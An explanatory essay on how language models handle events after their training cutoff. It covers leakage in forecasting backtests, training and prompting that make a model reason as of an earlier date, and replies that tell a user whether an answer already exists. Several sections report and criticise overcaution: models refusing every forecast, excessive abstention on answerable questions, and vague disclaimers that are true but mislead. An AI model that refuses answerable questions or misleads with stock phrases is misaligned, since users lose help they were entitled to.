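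A natural experiment avoids this problem by comparing two models on the same questions, which resolved in the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose training data ended in September 2024. On questions from after both models' cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek was not better in general.

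These four numbers give a rough estimate of how much DeepSeek gained from training on text from the period:

(0.23 − 0.136) − (0.21 − 0.204) = 0.088.

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) recommend this kind of comparison with a model that cannot have seen the outcomes. The comparison assumes that, without leaked knowledge, both models' forecasts would have worsened equally over time. That is doubtful here, because DeepSeek's training data included ordinary news from late 2024, which helps with forecasting even if it does not contain the outcomes. But the instruction ruled out that news too, so DeepSeek failed to follow it whether it used the outcomes or only the news.

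Comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff can be misleading. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their stated cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, where their Brier scores beat human forecasts by up to 0.061 more than on the later half. If the stated cutoffs are right, the models could not have memorised those outcomes, but they knew more about the months just before the questions. FutureSearch, which tests models on saved web pages, similarly warns that Claude Opus 5 may know better what to search for because its training ended closer to the events, even without knowing any outcomes.

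A sudden drop in performance exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of memorised outcomes than a gradual decline. Li and colleagues found such drops for both models in their natural experiment. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 after September 2024, and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 after January 2025.

A model does not have to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe a leaked forecast as a mixture of an honest forecast and the outcome, where w is the weight on the outcome:

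leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome.

If memory moves a forecast a share w of the way toward the actual outcome, the Brier score falls by a share w(2 − w). Suppose the forecast would be 50% without memory of the outcome, and the event happened. With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 75% and the Brier score drops from 0.25 to 0.0625, which is three quarters of the improvement that perfect memory would bring. If every forecast moved by the same share, a fall from 0.24 to 0.11 would require a w of only about 0.32.

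Not every backtest is necessarily badly contaminated. Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff in leading models. In five other cases that had looked suspicious in the simple before-and-after comparison, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested, although their method can miss small effects.

### Better instructions

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether three models could answer as if their knowledge ended in an earlier year. They succeeded about 82.5% of the time on direct questions, such as who is president of the United States, and about 70% of the time when defining words with new meanings, such as "TikTok".

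Models told to pretend that their knowledge ended at an earlier date succeeded about 19.2% of the time on questions that a later event affected only indirectly. For example, a model told to pretend that its cutoff is in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020. If it answers 2021, it is using information about the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention.

Two reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70–72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48–53%, compared with 13–20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The tasks differ, which may explain why Li and colleagues found larger gaps in reasoning models. A model that knows the Games were postponed can work out that the original date was 2020, but it is much harder to work out what probability it would have assigned to a ceasefire if it had never learned the outcome.

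*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* improved the instructions by having models write one or two short sentences before answering. The first states the pretended cutoff, and the second summarises the model's knowledge of the topic up to that point, with dates. The table shows how often models chose the correct answer to the indirect questions.

| Model | Instruction only | With both sentences | With step-by-step reasoning |
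|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 59% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 66% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 70% | 61% |

Reasoning step by step may hurt because it brings up facts the model should ignore. In one example, a model told to pretend its cutoff was the end of 2020 was asked whether Bitcoin was legal tender in El Salvador. It first described the June 2021 vote that made it so, then noted that the vote came after its cutoff and answered no. The answer was right, but the pretended cutoff had clearly not removed the model's knowledge of the vote.

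In the same study, Llama 3.3 also had to say whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with pretended cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The two sentences raised its success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. However, the right answer was always no, so a model that denied every event would have scored 100%.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that such prompts fail because models cannot reliably date their own knowledge. Its method checks when each claim in a forecast's reasoning became known and keeps only the claims that pass.

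### Teaching a model to check dates

Training can also teach a model to check dates itself. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write short critiques explaining whether each answer used information from after a given date. They then trained two small Qwen models to write such critiques and tested whether the models' own answers improved.

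The critiques distinguish planned events from events that have happened. One answer, supposedly written on 1 January 2020, stated that the Olympic torch relay "began on March 26, 2020". According to the critique, one could say on 1 January only that the relay was scheduled to begin on 26 March. The organisers postponed the Games two days before the relay was due to start, so it did not begin on that date.

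In one test, models were asked for the date of an unexpected event, such as the rescue of twelve boys from a cave in Thailand, using only information available 1, 14 or 30 days before it. The correct answer was always "I don't know". The table shows how often the models gave the actual date.

| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 13% | 7% |
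| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 42% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 2% | 0% | 1% |

A model that always answered "I don't know" would have scored zero throughout, so the last row is less impressive than it looks. A second test is more informative because the models had to write facts about a topic as of an earlier date. Training the same Qwen model reduced the share of claims that used later information from 21.8% to 14.0%. The share that were correct as of that date rose from 61.7% to 66.2%, so the model had not just become vaguer.

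The critiques teach a model to hold back facts from after a certain date. They do not teach it to conclude that a scheduled event it missed, such as the World Cup final, has probably taken place, which a chatbot also needs to do.

### Changing the model's internal numbers

In *Forecasting With LLMs*, Merchant and Levy (2026) tried to reduce hindsight without retraining the model. They used a program that breaks down a model's internal numbers into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

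To find features related to time, the researchers asked models about past events on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, and told them that today was the day betting opened. A model that chose the favourite at the time was probably reasoning from that date, while one that chose an unlikely outcome that later came true was probably using hindsight. The researchers then amplified features that were more active in the first case.

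In another task, the models predicted which companies a firm would try to buy. Viasat announced its purchase of Inmarsat in November 2021. Asked to predict Viasat's targets as of October 2020, a model named Inmarsat in 5 of 8 answers normally and in 2 of 8 with the feature amplified. For Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard, the count fell from 7 to 3. These are selected examples, but the models also showed less hindsight across the full sets of questions about company purchases and drug companies, while their scores on two general tests stayed above 90% of the original level. Stronger amplification garbled the text.

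The method did not reliably change answers to the market questions the researchers had used to find the features. They suspect that a model may not know which outcome people expected at the time, so discouraging the actual outcome does not lead it to the expected one.

A lower count doesn't always mean less hindsight. In one of the Microsoft answers with the feature amplified, the model mentioned the Activision deal in its reasoning, wrote that nobody could have known about it in January 2021, and suggested Discord instead. Someone forecasting at the time might well have named Activision, so ruling it out because the deal later happened is still using hindsight.

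### How well do models forecast open questions?

Tests on real future events avoid all these problems. In its tournaments, Metaculus compares AI forecasting programs, or bots, with professional human forecasters. The table shows the bot team's scores against the professionals, taken from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means that both did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
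|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026 was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The result compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, so it does not show how a typical bot performs. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

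ForecastBench gives a similar result. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from those.

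Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, and in its own work it has not found AI models to be as good, though it says its sample is small. It also cites the professionals' large lead in Metaculus tournaments, but according to Wilson's figures that lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

"I cannot predict the future" is therefore a poor reason for a model to refuse every forecast. Professional forecasters cannot know open outcomes either, and their probabilities are still useful. An honest forecast may be close to 50% for short-term share prices, but the best AI systems can do considerably better on many other questions.

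But a chatbot's forecast may be much worse than these systems'. The leading system on ForecastBench searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. The nine older models that Li and colleagues tested averaged 0.24 on the events they had missed, barely better than always forecasting 50%.

Tournament bots also have an advantage unrelated to skill, because the organisers choose questions that are still open. Users may ask a chatbot about anything, so it needs to work out whether the result is already available before giving a probability.

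## Why do models give the same disclaimer for both, and what should they say?

A chatbot that declines a question about events after its cutoff often responds with "As of my last update, I don't have that information", which suits an event it missed, or "I cannot predict the future", which suits an outcome that is still undecided. But for a model without a search tool, both sentences are true in either case, so it can use them without working out whether the event has happened, which leaves the user to guess.

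### How a true sentence can mislead

The table shows what a user in December 2026 is likely to conclude from each phrase.

| | Who won the 2026 World Cup? | Who will win the 2028 US election? |
|---|---|---|
| "As of my last update, I don't have that information" | There is a result, so look it up | Someone already knows the winner (wrong) |
| "I cannot predict the future" | The final is still to come (wrong) | Nobody knows yet |

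A colleague who says "I haven't read the minutes" implies that somebody has written them, although the sentence would also be true if the meeting were next week. The philosopher Paul Grice called this a conversational implicature. Listeners assume that a speaker gives the relevant reason, and they draw conclusions from it. A speaker or a model can cancel the implication by adding a few words, such as "and I'm not sure the meeting has taken place".

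Wrongly concluding that the World Cup is still to come is usually more harmful than wrongly concluding that the 2028 election has been decided. People who look for the election's winner will soon notice that the articles are all about polls and candidates. But they have no reason to look for the result of an event they think hasn't happened yet. For example, someone who wrongly believes that parliament hasn't yet passed a new rent law may keep relying on the old one.

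Another problem with "my last update" is that it doesn't give a date. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a system prompt dated 9 November 2026, points out that users can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier replies that report a different cutoff may still be accurate. "My last update" could then mean two different dates in the same conversation. Models can avoid this ambiguity by stating the date, as in "My training data ends in January 2026."

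### Where the phrases come from

Some of the disclaimer's wording comes from developers. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2024), a system prompt from July 2024, gives the current date and describes the model's knowledge base as "last updated on August 2023". It instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from the cutoff month would, as does the later prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, but a model can simply repeat the "last updated" phrase.

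Training examples strongly affect whether a model declines to answer. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) used language models to invent events for 2030 to 2035, such as typhoons, elections and a World Cup. They checked the events by hand and tested ways of teaching them to existing models. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of a set of unanswerable questions. After training only on news-style articles about 15 of the invented disasters, it declined 1.4%. The articles did not answer those questions, so the model had mostly stopped declining questions it could not answer. When the training also included examples of good refusals and general instruction data, the model again declined 83%.

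Developers can also reward caution directly. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small models on questions about dated facts, some of which had no answer. For instance, GPT-4o named a husband when asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, although she had none in that period. In training, a model earned 1 point for writing "No Answer" when there was none and up to 2 points for a correct answer. It earned nothing for declining an answerable question or answering an unanswerable one. If u is the chance that a question has no answer, and c is the chance that the model's answer is right if there is one, declining pays better when

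u > 2c(1 − u).

A model that is sure it would answer correctly if an answer exists should therefore decline only if u is above 67%. If c is 50%, the threshold is 50%. Partial credit for nearly correct answers further reduces the incentive to decline. The model trained with this reward recognised 20% more of the unanswerable questions than a version trained only on examples, but Zhou and colleagues still found a risk of overconfidence.

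Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model for inserting a marker wherever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned nothing with the marker and lost 2 points without it. If q is the chance that the answer is right, the marker pays off when

3.5q > 5q − 2(1 − q),

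which is when q is below about 57%. After training, 59% of wrong answers came with the marker, up from 38%, and accuracy rose from 18% to 29%.

Both rewards depend on whether the model signals doubt, but not on the reason for it. "No Answer" earns the same point whether the answer is on a news site or doesn't exist. A model trained this way gains nothing by telling the two cases apart, and a phrase that fits both is the safest one to learn. This may be why models use the same disclaimer for both, although neither study tested stock phrases.

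Guo and colleagues use the terms epistemic and aleatoric, but they define them by the model's confidence. They call a wrong answer epistemic if the model was more than 50% confident and aleatoric otherwise. If a model named the wrong World Cup winner with 40% confidence, the error would count as aleatoric, even though the winner is on record.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), treats uncertainty in general terms. The October 2025 version lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors, along with giving users the information they need "to make their own informed decisions" (OpenAI, 2025). The second item is a good argument for a more specific disclaimer, because a user can't decide whether to search or wait without knowing whether a result exists.

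The rule about uncertainty is also easy to override. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline. In the April 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) explains that context can override a guideline without the user mentioning it. For example, a request to speak like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. A request for a one-word answer might therefore remove a caveat. The rule against lying ranks higher, but a misleading sentence that is literally true may not break it.

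Anthropic gives a more detailed instruction for one event that Claude Opus 5 missed, the suspension of two other Claude models in June 2026. The company wants Claude to confirm what the notice in its prompt describes, so that it "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Because the situation may have changed since then, it also wants Claude to search for newer information if it can, and otherwise refer the user to Anthropic's website.

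Under the same prompt, Claude should not give a dose of a child's medicine from memory if it can't find the product's label. It should instead refer the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. A model should decline a question about an unseen event the same way, because the user then learns that an answer exists and where to find it.

These prompts show only part of what Anthropic tells its models. For current models, Anthropic publishes the version of the core prompt used in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions for chats with search. An unofficial comparison by elvec1o, *Claude Opus 4.7*, lists a new section called "search_first" at the top of that model's behaviour rules in April 2026. A model that searches first needs a cutoff disclaimer less often.

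### Teaching a model to explain why it declines

*Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* was an early attempt to replace bare refusals with reasons. It had two small models write their own training examples. The researchers supplied five pairs of questions, each with one about the past and one about the future, such as who was governor of Texas in 2003 and who will be governor in 2033. Following these examples, the models turned 824 answerable questions into questions about the future. In another prompt, the researchers told the models that each new question was "futuristic" and asked them to explain why this made it unanswerable.

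The model then compared each new question and reply with the original question and answer, scored the difference from 0 to 100, and kept only pairs that scored above 80. This removed rewritten questions that were still too close to the answerable ones. The model then trained on its own explanations. The process ran three times.

Human graders scored replies from one of the models, Vicuna, on a scale from 0 to 2. On future questions, honesty rose from 0.98 to 1.65 and understanding from 0.95 to 1.73. Helpfulness hardly changed, from 1.88 to 1.95. The other model, LLaMA-2, improved at recognising future questions, from 0.22 to 0.95 (out of 1) on the researchers' own test and from 0.36 to 0.70 on another team's. The smaller gain on the second test suggests that the model had partly learned the style of the researchers' questions.

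The future questions are easy to recognize because the years in the five examples run from 2033 to 3000. A model can learn that a distant year means "unanswerable" without knowing its cutoff or today's date. The other unanswerable questions were incomplete, incorrect or ambiguous, so the training had no examples of events that the model had missed.

The researchers also tried a different filter, which scored replies from 1 to 5 and gave the lowest score to those that failed to answer because the model couldn't get the latest information. That reason is wrong for a question about the governor of Texas in 2033 but correct for one about the World Cup final of July 2026. A filter like this would teach a model not to give that reason even when it is correct.

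Zheng and colleagues teach a model different refusals for different gaps in its knowledge. Their method, SYNAPSE, first trains the model on articles about the invented events, as if its cutoff were December 2035. It then trains the model to prefer the better reply in each of many pairs. For unanswerable questions, the better reply gives a reason that depends on the question.

| What the question is about | Reason in the better reply |
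|---|---|
| An unfamiliar event dated 2030–2035 | The model has no record of such an event |
| An event dated 2036 or later | The event is after the cutoff |
| A minor detail of a familiar event, such as the temperature that day | The model knows about the event but not the detail |

The worse reply invents an answer. For questions that the model should be able to answer, the worse reply can be a refusal that blames the cutoff or a claim that the disaster never happened, so the training also discourages needless disclaimers and false denials.

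But none of the refusals is meant for events that are still undecided. If someone using such a model in June 2036 asks about an earthquake in January 2036 and an election in November 2036, the model has learned to give the same refusal because both dates are after its cutoff, although the earthquake has happened and the election has not. The rule compares the event's date only with the cutoff. The model would also have to compare it with the present date to tell the two cases apart.

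The "no record" refusal has weaknesses too. A missing record proves little about events near a real model's cutoff, and a user may take "I have no record of that" to mean that the event didn't happen.

Zheng and colleagues tested refusals with 258 unanswerable questions, measuring how often the models abstained, not whether they gave the right reason. After training with 542 inserted facts, the abstention rate rose from 81% to 83% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 75% for Gemma 3 4B, but fell from 77% to 66% for Olmo 3 7B. Researchers could count how often models give the same disclaimer for missed events and undecided ones by changing the present date in the prompt, as in the Bitcoin example, and checking whether the model's reason changes.

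### When models decline too often

A model that learns to decline may also decline questions it could answer. When Zheng and colleagues tested several methods that look up facts in a collection instead of training the model on them, Llama 3.1 8B abstained 72.53% of the time and gave only 17.09% correct answers. The researchers blame excessive abstention "even when relevant facts are present" in one passage, but explain in another that the methods often failed to retrieve the relevant facts. Many of these refusals may therefore have been reasonable, since the model had not been given the answer.

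Methods that put the facts into the prompt give better evidence. With these methods, the models answered 91% of simple questions correctly, so an invented date in the 2030s was not enough to make them refuse. They still abstained on 44% of questions about the consequences of an event, such as what a typhoon did to local jobs. The models had to infer those consequences from the supplied facts, so some caution was justified.

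The balance between accuracy and abstention depends on the training data. When Zheng and colleagues raised the share of examples that reward abstention from 10% to 50%, accuracy on answerable questions fell by 6.2%, while the abstention rate rose by nearly 53%. The order of the data also mattered. Alternating between the event examples and general training data at every step gave 89.5% accuracy, but the model declined only 2.9% of unanswerable questions. Alternating in longer blocks gave 77.9% accuracy and 82.9% abstention, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the model that almost never abstains.

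### What a model could say instead

The following replies are for a model without search whose training data ends in January 2026. For the first two, the prompt gives a date in December 2026.

If the user asks who won the World Cup, the model could reply:

> The final was due on 19 July, so there is almost certainly a winner. My training data ends in January 2026, but a sports site will have the result.

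If the user asks who will win the 2028 presidential election:

> Nobody knows yet, because the election is on 7 November 2028. I can give you a forecast, but it would be based on information from January 2026.

In the second reply, the model should mention its cutoff only because the cutoff affects the forecast. If the model put the cutoff first, the user might think that newer information would include the winner.

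Sometimes a model can't tell which kind of question it faces. If the prompt contains no date and the user asks who won control of the House in the 2026 midterms, the model can make its reply conditional:

> The election is on 3 November 2026. If that date has passed, a news site should have the result. If not, nobody knows it yet.

This reply is useful in either case because the user almost certainly knows today's date. The model gives the date of the election, and the user can compare the two.

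For an unscheduled event, such as a minister's resignation, the date is not enough, so the model should describe the situation at its cutoff:

> She was still in office in January 2026, when my training data ends. She may have resigned since then, so it's worth checking a recent report.

An election count that takes weeks falls between these cases. If someone asks a week after the midterms how many House seats the Democrats won, the model should explain that voting is over and some results are known, but some races may still be undecided.

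### Are longer disclaimers worth it?

Anthropic wants caveats to be brief. In its prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also asks that every word "should mean something different and additive", and warns that clichés usually add no meaning. This guidance is a reason to drop the stock phrases without replacing them with a paragraph about how language models work.

The World Cup reply above has 29 words, while "As of my last update, I don't have that information" has 10. At four words per second, the longer reply takes about five more seconds to read. If a misunderstanding wastes a minute of a user's time, the longer reply saves time overall as long as it prevents one for at least one user in twelve. In a voice conversation, at about two and a half words per second, the longer reply takes about eight more seconds, so it would have to prevent a misunderstanding for about one user in eight.

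A clear disclaimer can also be short. "That final should be over, but my data ends in January 2026" has 12 words, and "Nobody knows yet, because the election is in 2028" has nine, one fewer than the phrase about the last update.

The more serious problem with a specific disclaimer is that it can be false. A model that mistakes its cutoff for the present may say "Nobody knows yet" about something that has already been decided, while "I don't have that information" would still be true. Developers who mainly want to avoid false statements may prefer the vague phrase, but it doesn't tell users whether the answer exists yet.

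The less certain the date is, the more a model should hedge. In the earlier estimate for a model with no date in its prompt, the World Cup final was 95% likely to be over, so "almost certainly" is enough. Control of the House was only 65% likely to be known, so the longer conditional reply is justified.

Disclaimers also lose their value if they appear everywhere. In Zhang and Choi's test, GPT-4 added its warning to most answers that had not changed as well as to those that had. Users who see a warning that often will probably stop reading it. A model should give the warning only when an answer is likely to have changed, and include the date of its information.
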